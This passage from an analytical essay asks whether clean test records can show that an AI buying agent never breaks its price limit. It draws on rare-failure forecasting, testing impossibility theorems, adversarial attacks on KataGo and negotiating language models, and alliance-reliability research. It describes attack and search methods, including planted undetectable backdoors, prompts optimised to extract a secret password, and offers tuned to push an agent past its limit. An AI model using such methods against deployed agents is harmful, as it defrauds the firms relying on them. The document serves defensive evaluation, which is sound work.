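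They also found that a method called *importance sampling* can estimate such small probabilities from fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely it is under the original model relative to the copy. If the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in ten, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires the model's weights, so it goes beyond black-box testing, though anyone with a fully disclosed policy has them. It reduces the number of samples needed for each situation, but the firm still has to work out which situations to examine.

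### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting only failures discards information about near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to predict failures at much larger volumes of use than they tested. For each test query x, they estimate f(x), the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

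To describe this growth, they convert each probability into a score, s = −ln(−ln f(x)), which rises as f(x) rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(s) is the share of queries that score above s, then

ln S(s) ≈ a × s + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. To forecast the worst score in n queries, they set S(s) to 1/n and solve for s. This gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n exceeds.

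Suppose the firm measures f(x) for 1,000 offers. One offer in 100 has an overpayment probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 1,000. On the line through these two points, the highest probability rises to its square root with every tenfold increase in the number of offers. The worst of 10,000 offers should therefore make the agent overpay about 3% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. If the firm had instead run each of its 1,000 offers once and counted failures, it would almost certainly have seen no overpayment and so had no warning of this risk.

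Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the models and test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In most of these experiments, they read the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model because repeated sampling takes far more computation. A tester who sees only the agent's actions would have to sample repeatedly.

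The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and they leave that case to later work. The firm could therefore use the method to forecast the worst of next year's 2,000 purchases if sellers keep writing offers as they did before. The forecast wouldn't cover a seller who looks for an offer that works, because that seller's offers don't come from the same distribution.

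The forecasts can fail even without an adversary. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to eleven ordinary language models, using real user prompts labelled toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven. By contrast, Angell and colleagues got accurate forecasts when they split 7,725 reworded harmful requests at random and used 30% of them to predict the worst case among the rest.

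Schwarzer and Niekum explain how such a forecast can be too low. Some kinds of input are common enough to appear in use but too rare to appear in the test, and a line through the scores of the common kinds may not predict theirs. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these. The problem gets worse if the test and later inputs come from different distributions. They prove that the highest scores can then differ by any amount once the number of inputs is large enough, even if the two distributions are very close by standard measures.

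Their remedy is to train the model until its highest scores follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. A firm could train a buying agent this way, but they tested the trained models only on the kinds of input included in the training, and a seller's new trick may be of another kind.

### Choosing each test in the light of earlier ones

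A tester can also search for failures directly, for example by trying more surcharges after the agent hesitates over one. Jones and colleagues object that such searches can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice. This is fair when nobody chooses the situations, but a seller can make a rare failure occur in every deal, so the firm should want to know about it.

A failed test proves that the agent can overpay. It is much harder to prove the opposite, as Wu and colleagues show with a theorem about very simple policies. Write each situation as a string of b bits, so that there are 2^b situations, and let the policy either keep or break the commitment in each. The tester may choose any string, look at the result, and use it to choose the next. After T tests, the tester estimates how many strings break the commitment. The estimate must be within t of the true number with probability at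 least 2/3. No tester can achieve this for every policy that a small circuit can compute if

T × (2t + 1) ≤ 2^(b−2).

A circuit here is a network of elementary logic gates, and it counts as small if the number of gates grows only in proportion to b. The proof hides a block of failures at a random place:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the policy. On heads, the policy never defects. On tails, read the strings as binary numbers, pick a random run of 2t + 1 consecutive ones, and let the policy defect on exactly those.
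2. Take a tester who follows a fixed rule. As long as every test passes, the rule produces the same list of at most T strings, whichever policy the coin chose. Adapting to the results makes no difference until a test fails.
3. A random run contains any given string on the list with a probability of about (2t + 1)/2^b. The probability that it contains at least one of them is therefore at most about T × (2t + 1)/2^b, which under the condition is no more than a quarter.
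4. In the other three quarters of cases, all the tests pass on both heads and tails, so the tester gives the same estimate for both. The true number of failures is 0 on heads and 2t + 1 on tails, and no estimate is within t of both. Since the coin is fair, the tester is wrong at least half the time.
5. The overall probability of error is therefore about 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 or more, which exceeds the permitted 1/3. A tester who also makes random choices is in effect picking one fixed rule from many, and each of them does at least this badly on average. So there is at least one policy for which this tester is wrong too often.
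6. All the policies in the argument are simple. To decide whether to defect, the circuit only checks that the string is no smaller than the first in the run and no larger than the last, and these two comparisons take a number of gates proportional to b.

There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. Certifying that none of them fails requires t = 0, and the condition becomes T ≤ 2^38. So 2^38 tests, about 275 billion, are not enough, even though they cover a quarter of all inputs and the tester is allowed to be wrong one time in three. Nor are 137 million tests enough to estimate the number of failing inputs to within 1,000.

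This is compatible with the sampling bound. If the test distribution weights all the strings equally, 10,000 clean random tests still show, at 95% confidence, that at most 0.03% of the strings fail. But 0.03% of 1.1 trillion is about 330 million strings, and a seller needs only one that fails.

A program running a million tests a second could try every 40-bit input in 13 days. But 40 bits hold only five characters of plain text. Trying every eight-character input would take the same program almost 600,000 years, and real offers are pages long.

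If the policy fails on a single 40-bit string, even many tests achieve little, because each pass eliminates only one of 1.1 trillion possible strings. Someone who could read the circuit would find the string immediately, because it is one of the numbers the circuit compares.

Wu and colleagues also give an example in which a handful of random tests is enough. Suppose the tester knows that the policy adds up some fixed selection of the input's bits and defects when the sum is odd. If the selection is empty, the policy never defects. If it contains at least one bit, flipping that bit always changes whether the sum is odd. The policy therefore defects on exactly one of any two strings that differ only in that bit, and so on half of all strings. Twenty random tests would miss this with a probability of less than one in a million. A few tests are enough, even if the inputs are the same 40-bit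 strings as before, because the tester knows that a policy that defects on one input also defects on a vast number of others.

The firm would be in a similar position if it knew that its agent works out the full price correctly, pays if the price is at or below some fixed threshold, and refuses otherwise. One test at a cent above the limit would then be enough, since an agent that refuses that price also refuses every higher one. But the firm would have to learn from the agent's code that it works this way.

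### Unequal information

Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns how many failures exist, whereas the firm wants to know how often sellers will bring them about. Srivastava studies testers who try to estimate that rate. Each situation belongs to the defection set with a small probability r, and the results of earlier tests reveal nothing about the situations not yet tested. Every new test then finds a defection with probability r, however cleverly the tester chose it, and m tests find at least one with a probability of at most m × r. Srivastava proves that for any tester there is a policy for which the estimated failure rate in use is wrong, on average, by at least

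(r/4) × (1 − m × r).

With r at one in 100,000 and m at 10,000, this is only about two in a million. For the same r and m, Srivastava's bound for a tester who only draws random situations from D can reach 0.23, because it allows for the possibility that every situation in use lies in the defection set.

Srivastava attributes the difference to information. If the defection set is placed at random, a seller who chooses situations blindly hits it no more often than a random test does. The rate in use can therefore be much higher than r only if whoever chooses the situations knows something the tester did not.

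With a disclosed policy, the firm and the sellers have the same network, so it may seem that neither side knows more. But the sellers can search for longer. Suppose both sides use the same search method, and each run independently finds a defection with some unknown probability e. The probability that the firm finds nothing in n runs and the sellers then find something in k runs is

(1 − e)^n × (1 − (1 − e)^k).

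If both sides make the same number of runs, this is at most 25%, whatever e is. If the firm makes ten times as many runs as the sellers, it is at most 3.5%. If the sellers make ten times as many as the firm, it can be as high as 72%. The firm stops testing when it publishes its record, while sellers can keep testing for as long as the agent is in use, perhaps with better methods.

Knowledge of a network's flaws is most unequal when the people who trained it planted one themselves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove that, in certain kinds of network, hidden triggers can escape detection even when all the weights are published. A firm that buys its agent from a supplier therefore has to consider whether the supplier could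 gain by selling knowledge of such a trigger to the other side.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

An engineer might reasonably object that nobody builds a buying agent by hiding a random block of failures in it, and the theorems are not evidence that any particular agent has a hidden flaw. Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Wu and colleagues prove their theorem for circuits and only expect something similar to hold for neural networks. The results on hidden triggers require a dishonest trainer, and Bogdanov and colleagues restrict theirs to networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training.

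The theorems show that a clean test record cannot establish a claim such as "this agent never overpays" without a further assumption about the agent. The assumption behind the objection is that networks trained in the ordinary way don't have isolated failures in arbitrary places.

There is evidence for a version of this assumption. Failures of trained agents often follow patterns, and when Uesato and colleagues used such patterns to choose tests, they needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a fall in the median humanoid agent. Adaptive testing is therefore well worth doing. A firm that has done it thoroughly can be more confident than one that has run the same number of random tests, but sellers can use the same patterns to choose the situation.

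Ordinary networks can also be more erratic than the objection suggests. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The rewording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A tester who ran the original 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. But a failure of this kind takes very little effort to find, unlike a single failing string among a trillion, because a seller could try 25 wordings in a few minutes.

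If the firm wants to rely on the ordinary behaviour of networks, it should state its assumption as a number. For example, it might assume that any flaw in its agent affects at least one in 10,000 offers drawn from D. About 30,000 clean random tests would then exclude a flaw at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the twenty tests in the odd-sums example. The firm would have to defend that figure, which looks hard for an agent that reads free text, because a flaw that depends on exact wording may affect far fewer than one in 10,000 past offers.

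## How situations that cause failure are found

A seller with a copy of the buying agent can search for an offer that makes it overpay. The danger depends less on how rare such offers were in the past than on how hard they are to find. Researchers have run such searches against simulated robots and cars, Go programs, and negotiating agents, and found failures in policies that did very well in ordinary situations.

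A searcher can *select* a situation that the test distribution D would produce sooner or later. For example, a seller might go through thousands of ordinary contracts to find one that confuses the agent. A searcher can also *construct* a situation that D would practically never produce, such as a contract with a clause that no contract has ever contained. The firm would eventually find the confusing ordinary contract if it tested enough draws from D, but no realistic number of draws would turn up the new clause.

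### Selecting from ordinary situations

Uesato and colleagues tested simulated humanoids that, in the median case, fell once in 110,000 random episodes. Each episode began in a randomly drawn standing pose and counted as a failure if the humanoid's head dropped below a set height. A searcher could choose the starting pose only from those the random draw produced, and the only feedback it got was whether the humanoid fell.

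Falls were too rare for the searcher to learn from the finished agent which poses were dangerous, so the researchers learned from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often:

1. During training, they recorded each starting pose, how far the training had got, and whether the figure fell.
2. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of a fall.
3. To search, they drew a batch of poses at random, scored each with the second network, and ran the finished agent only from the pose with the highest score.
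4. If the figure stayed up, they drew a new batch and tried again.

This search took 33 episodes to produce a fall in the median agent, and between 19 and 56 across the five agents tested. Scoring a pose takes almost no computation compared with simulating an episode, so the average search took six minutes, while random testing took 77 hours. Training the second network added 70 minutes.

Uesato and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why old failures help to find new ones. In the model, the probability of a fall is g(x) × h, where g(x) depends only on the pose x and h only on how unsteady the agent is. If an early version falls 1,000 times as often as the finished one, its records contain 1,000 times as many falls to learn g from. Learning g is enough because the search only has to rank the poses, and h doesn't affect the ranking. Real agents fit this model only roughly, and the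 method fails if the finished agent falls for reasons unrelated to the earlier falls.

The same method worked on an agent that drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks. Random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to make the car hit a wall, and the search needed five.

None of the chosen poses or tracks was unusual. Keeping the best of N random draws makes any situation at most N times as likely, so the density ratio is at most N. The rate of falls rose from one in 110,000 to one in 33, so each batch must have contained at least about 3,300 poses. A seller might likewise score about 3,300 ordinary offers and send only the highest-scoring one. At that ratio, the buying firm could overpay in every deal despite its bound of 0.0003, even though each offer could have come from its own records.

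Finding one failure is also much easier than measuring how often failures occur. Even with the second network to guide them, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, about 450 times as many as they needed to find a single fall.

### Constructing positions in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and is much stronger than any human at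 4,096 visits per move.

Researchers looked for ways to beat the Go program KataGo using only legal moves. They could run its network on any board position but did not read its weights, and the network stayed fixed throughout. A seller who can run a disclosed buying agent is in much the same position.

They trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The adversary played at random at first and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved on to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search. As with the humanoid, the weaker versions provided the failures to learn from.

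The first adversary took about 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbade such passes, and the same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

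The researchers repeated the search against the patched program. This time it took 2,223 processor-days, 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and produced an attack they call *cyclic*. The adversary draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

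The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 973 of 1,000 against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into these positions, which KataGo misevaluates. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. A tester who drew positions from ordinary games would probably have reported an excellent record for KataGo.

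Ordinary play still gives that impression. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match against KataGo. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the second with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin also won the deciding game. By contrast, a Go expert among Wang's colleagues learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

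Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading Go programs. The unaltered adversary did less well against those programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A person who understood the attack could adapt it to a new opponent much better than the adversary could. Keeping a policy secret may therefore give limited protection if a similar one is public, because a seller can find a trick that works on the public policy and try it on the secret one.

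Losing a game of Go doesn't break a commitment, and a buying agent may not have a comparable weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that no computer can play Go perfectly, so KataGo was bound to have weak spots. Keeping to a price limit is far simpler, and ordinary code can do it perfectly. On the other hand, Go gives the defender advantages that a buying agent lacks. KataGo learned by playing against an opponent who was trying to win, and a Go opponent can only place a stone or pass, whereas a seller can write any text. The Go results show that a system can play excellently for years and still have a serious weakness, but they don't establish how likely a buying agent is to have one.

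Searches for situations in which a model breaks a rule are a closer parallel. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes several attacks that use only legal chess moves to make a move-generating model play an illegal one. One attack picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picks the move that most disturbs the model's internal representation of the board, as read by a separate program. A third picks moves to which the model gives low probability, which leads to unfamiliar positions without targeting a particular error. A seller dealing with a disclosed agent could adapt the first attack by choosing, at each turn, the message most likely to make the agent accept a price above its limit.

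### Retraining and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that by May 2023 the retrained network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. When the network searched with only 32 visits, the adversary won none of 50 games.

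The program lost none of its 50 games against that adversary, so the zero-failure formula puts its loss rate against that adversary below 5.8% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only if the adversary doesn't change. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the retrained network, and it then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still attacked rings of stones, but in a slightly different way.

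Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The first was KataGo's own continued retraining with a growing collection of attack positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the program retrained with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design caused the weakness.

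| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
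| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attacks again exploited rings of stones. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. Training the gift adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds of retraining, the program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series most of the time, as long as it used some search. The separately trained attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports that the adapted attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Each defence also increased the computation needed for a successful attack. But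 Tseng and colleagues could always find one, often with a small fraction of the computation used to train the defended program.

They conclude that defending against a known attack is easy but defending against new ones is hard. A human player sees only slight differences between the rings and finds each about equally easy to handle. The retrained programs apparently learned to handle particular versions of the ring without learning the general rule. The buying firm could run into the same problem if it retrained its agent on foreign-currency surcharges and a seller then stated the surcharge as a percentage or moved it to an appendix.

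These results are at least two years old, and the programs have changed since. Tseng and colleagues thought a fully robust Go program might still be possible, for instance by training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks. They also suggested updating the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it. A firm that relies on a published, fixed policy could do this only by publishing a new version each time, and it would need to test each one.

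More recent evidence suggests that the weakness persists. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the best current programs by pretending to play like a fool, even after giving the program nine stones. This was a remark, not a controlled test. Shin's match a month earlier has little bearing here, because Shin won by guarding the initial lead and playing the endgame well.

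Situations that cause failure can also be found without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game settings in which a policy does badly. It keeps a varied collection of promising settings and alters them step by step, with no training and no knowledge of how the policy is built. A seller could do the same by keeping offers that nearly worked and changing them one clause at a time.

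### Hostile and optimised negotiators

Experiments with negotiating agents come closer to the buying firm's case. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models buy 128 products, usually four times each, from a seller played by another language model. Each buyer had a private budget and was told to stay within it. The researchers counted how often a buyer offered more than its budget. Such an offer ended the negotiation at once, so no overpayment followed, but it is the nearest thing in these experiments to a broken commitment.

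The test used a neutral seller and three hostile ones, which differed only in a short paragraph of instructions. The begging seller pleaded for a better price in a sad and desperate tone, the insulting seller used threats and rude language, and the unyielding seller refused almost every offer. The table gives the share of negotiations in which the buyer bid above its budget.

| Buyer | Neutral | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
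|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.37% | 1.95% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.20% | 0.59% | 2.15% | 4.88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.62% | 10.16% | 36.91% | 51.95% |
| Qwen3-30B, before extra training | 10.35% | 7.81% | 18.95% | 36.72% |
| Qwen3-30B, after extra training | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 1.17% |

DeepSeek's results show, on a small scale, how a clean test can mislead. It made no excessive bids in 512 negotiations with the neutral seller. If those negotiations were independent, its violation rate would be below 0.6% at 95% confidence. Against the unyielding seller, it bid too much in 1.95% of cases. This comparison is rough because four negotiations over the same product are not fully independent. Llama's rise from 16% to 52%, however, is far too large to be chance.

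Llama and the untrained Qwen model exceeded their budgets less often with the begging seller than with the neutral one, so hostility did not always make things worse. The extra training, which penalised every bid above the budget, reduced how often the Qwen model exceeded its budget against the unyielding seller from 37% to about 1%, even though the model had trained only against a neutral seller.

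The sellers in this experiment used three fixed styles of hostile pressure. Nobody had tailored their wording to the buyer or selected the messages that worked. GPT-5.4's perfect record therefore covers only those three styles, and a seller who studied the model might find another that succeeds.

In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) did optimise one side, though with the roles reversed, by searching for ways a buyer could get a lower price from a seller. The buyer could take on any of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or happiness. A table of probabilities determined which emotion followed which, and before each message the buyer's model received an instruction such as "You feel angry". The researchers tested a population of these tables in negotiations and scored each by the savings it achieved and how many rounds the negotiation took. They kept the best tables, then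 combined them and changed them at random to make new ones. The sellers had no emotional instructions and did not adapt between rounds of the search.

After one round of this process, the buyer saved 11.4% of the seller's opening price on average. After three rounds it saved 35.4%, and after five it saved 41.7%. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 90% to 100% over the five rounds. With a population of 10 to 50 tables, five rounds require only 50 to 250 trials, plus some repeats.

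Optimisation can find failures that simpler tactics miss. Buyers using the evolved sequences of emotions got lower prices in all nine pairings of buyer and seller models, including those where the seller ran on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Those sellers conceded little more to a buyer who was always angry or always sad than to one with no emotional instructions, so a tester who had tried only those fixed emotions might have called them resistant to emotional pressure.

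Long and colleagues counted a deal only if the price was at least the seller's cost, so they measured only concessions within the seller's limits. Their results show that a search can find messages that win large concessions from an agent, but not that it can push an agent past a limit it is committed to keep. They also describe sellers who invented deadlines or made false claims about demand, and attribute these tactics to the optimisation, although only the buyers evolved in their setup.

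### When a search finds nothing

A firm that commissions its own search and finds no failures cannot conclude that the agent has none. In several of these experiments, some searches missed failures that existed.

Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler search on the humanoid by replaying the poses that had caused falls in training. For one of the five agents, every replayed pose was now safe. That agent had learned to handle those poses but could still fall from others.

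In Go, Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written attacks on the patched KataGo. None worked well, but the cyclic adversary won every game against the same program playing without search. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and retraining, and the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the programs they had trained to beat. The last adversary in the series beat all of those versions, even when they searched deeply, so the earlier adversaries' poor results had not shown that the versions were robust. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies.

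A failed search is still evidence, and it is stronger evidence if the same method has succeeded on similar agents. Suppose a search finds an overpayment in last year's version of the buying agent within 1,000 tries and finds none in this year's version after 100,000. The agent has probably improved against that kind of search, but the defection set B may still contain offers that a different method would find in ten tries.

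Such a search can give an estimate of how much it costs to find a failure. If a seller would have to spend $50,000 on computing and would gain $5 per deal, the search pays for itself only after 10,000 deals, or five years at the firm's rate of 2,000 purchases a year. But several sellers could share the cost and the gain. If 100 firms use the same agent and each makes that many purchases, the search could pay for itself in under three weeks. Once someone has published the trick, as happened with the cyclic attack, the next seller can use it for almost nothing.

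## Reading a record of real encounters

Suppose the buying agent has made 10,000 purchases over five years without once paying above its limit. The sellers decided what to send and whether to look for a weakness. The record therefore isn't a random sample of situations, though it looks like better evidence than 10,000 simulated negotiations because the sellers were real and some of them may have tried to get more.

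Political scientists have struggled with the same problem in studying military alliances. A defensive alliance is usually a public promise to help another state if someone attacks it, and the potential attacker decides whether and when to test that promise. Scholars have drawn very different conclusions from the record of two centuries of wars.

### How often allies kept their promises

Sabrosky found in 1980 that states had honoured only 27% of the alliances tested by war, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) put the figure at 74.5%. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann then extended the period to 2003 and got 50%. The most recent estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is about two-thirds.

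| Estimate | Period | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | about 67% |

The studies cover different periods and also use different rules for counting kept promises. The early studies measured whether a state joined its ally's war, while Leeds and colleagues checked whether it did what the treaty required. Many treaties do not oblige anyone to fight, and a state that promised only to stay neutral kept its word by doing so. Many also apply only to a particular enemy or region. For example, the United States belonged to SEATO, an alliance in South-East Asia, but had limited its promise to cases of communist aggression. When India and Pakistan went to war in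 1971, the United States had no duty under SEATO to defend Pakistan, although it had a separate agreement with Pakistan that did apply.

The definition of help matters too. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. Weapons, bases and shows of force do not count, even if they end the crisis. By this standard, the United States has honoured no alliance since 1945. Storm finds only five cases behind that result, and some are odd. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other. Another is the 1958 crisis over Taiwan. Most American defence treaties with a single partner require each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which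 need not mean going to war.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also count only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths in a year. This leaves out the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only event for which NATO has invoked its promise of collective defence.

Chiba and colleagues also find that alliances have been less reliable since 1945, especially those with many members, but they trace the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. Several allies that stay out of the same war for the same reason provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases, as do the 25 variations on one past deal.

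The firm has to make similar choices when it reads its own record. If the seller asked for more than the limit in only 400 of the 10,000 purchases, the agent had little opportunity to break its commitment in the other 9,600. Even if those 400 sellers had been a random sample, the zero-failure bound would be 0.75%, compared with 0.03% for the full 10,000.

### Which alliances come under attack

Attackers also choose their targets, a problem that better counting rules cannot fix. Smith (1996), in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, points out that we learn whether a state honours an alliance only when a war occurs, and that states consider how reliable alliances are before getting involved in one. An attacker prefers a victim whose allies will probably stay out. Stephen Long, in *A Winning Proposition?*, traces this argument to an earlier paper by Smith and explains that attackers disproportionately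 challenge alliances they judge unreliable, so broken promises are overrepresented in the record.

Suppose 90 of 100 alliances would hold under attack and 10 would fail. Attackers can only guess which are which, and they challenge 3 of the 90 and 6 of the 10. If all nine challenges lead to war, the allies keep their promise in three of the nine wars. A historian would report a reliability of 33%, although 90% of the alliances would have held.

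The bias can also go the other way, because the victims know something about their allies too. Smith finds that states with unreliable allies are more likely to surrender if attacked. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* (Johnson and Wolford 2023) studied disputes between 1816 and 2000, treating large recent changes in an ally's military strength as a sign that it had become less reliable. Challengers started more disputes with states whose allies looked unreliable, but those disputes were less likely to escalate. Johnson and Wolford attribute this to the concessions such states make to avoid fighting alone.

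If a state gives in without a war, its ally never has to keep or break its promise, so the record shows no failure. If four of the six states with unreliable allies give in, the record contains only five wars, and allies keep their promise in three of them, or 60%. If all six give in, the rate rises to 100%. The same 100 alliances can therefore appear anywhere from 33% to 100% reliable, depending on how many of the six states give in.

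A firm can accidentally bias the record in its agent's favor. If staff take over whenever a seller's message looks suspicious, the agent never handles the hardest negotiations. The firm can then truthfully say that the agent and staff together have never overpaid, but the record is weak evidence about how the agent would do alone.

Most alliances are never tested. By Storm's count, using Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, war tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944 but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. Wars between states have become rarer, and an alliance that deters every attacker never enters the record of tested alliances. NATO, for example, may be missing because it works. Storm concludes that alliances may be more reliable than the estimates suggest. This is plausible, but an alliance would also go untested if nobody had wanted to attack in the first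 place.

An ally differs from a disclosed policy in two ways. First, a state can change its mind. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, finds that changes after signing in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predict a broken promise. A fixed policy does not change, so its record does not go out of date for that reason. Second, an attacker can only guess what an ally will do, whereas a seller can run the buying agent's network and see. If attackers could privately test each of the 100 alliances, they would challenge only the ten that fail, so the share of promises kept in the resulting wars would be zero.

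### Why firm threats can appear to fail

Scholars also disagree about how often threats made during a crisis work. Huth and Russett identified 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the target. They judged that the defender's threat had worked in 34 of them, or 59%. Lebow and Stein reviewed most of the same cases and accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes.

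Both sides agreed on what a successful threat was but disagreed about the evidence. Huth and Russett looked for visible signs of intent, such as troop movements and official statements. Lebow and Stein wanted stronger evidence, including documents, that the challenger had seriously meant to attack and the defender to fight. They took the low success rate as a sign that leaders in a crisis are too biased to respond rationally to threats.

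Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that rational leaders could produce the same pattern. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, so a state that expects resistance will not start a crisis lightly. If it starts one anyway, it probably wants the prize very badly. The defender's threat is believable, but the challenger already expected it and goes ahead. A challenger that expected no resistance may only have been hoping for an easy gain, so even a threat it only half believes can be enough to make it stop.

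A more credible threat makes an attack less likely in any single crisis, but across a collection of crises, the more credible threats will tend to be the ones that failed. Lebow and Stein kept only cases with credible threats, so if Fearon is right, they should have found few successes.

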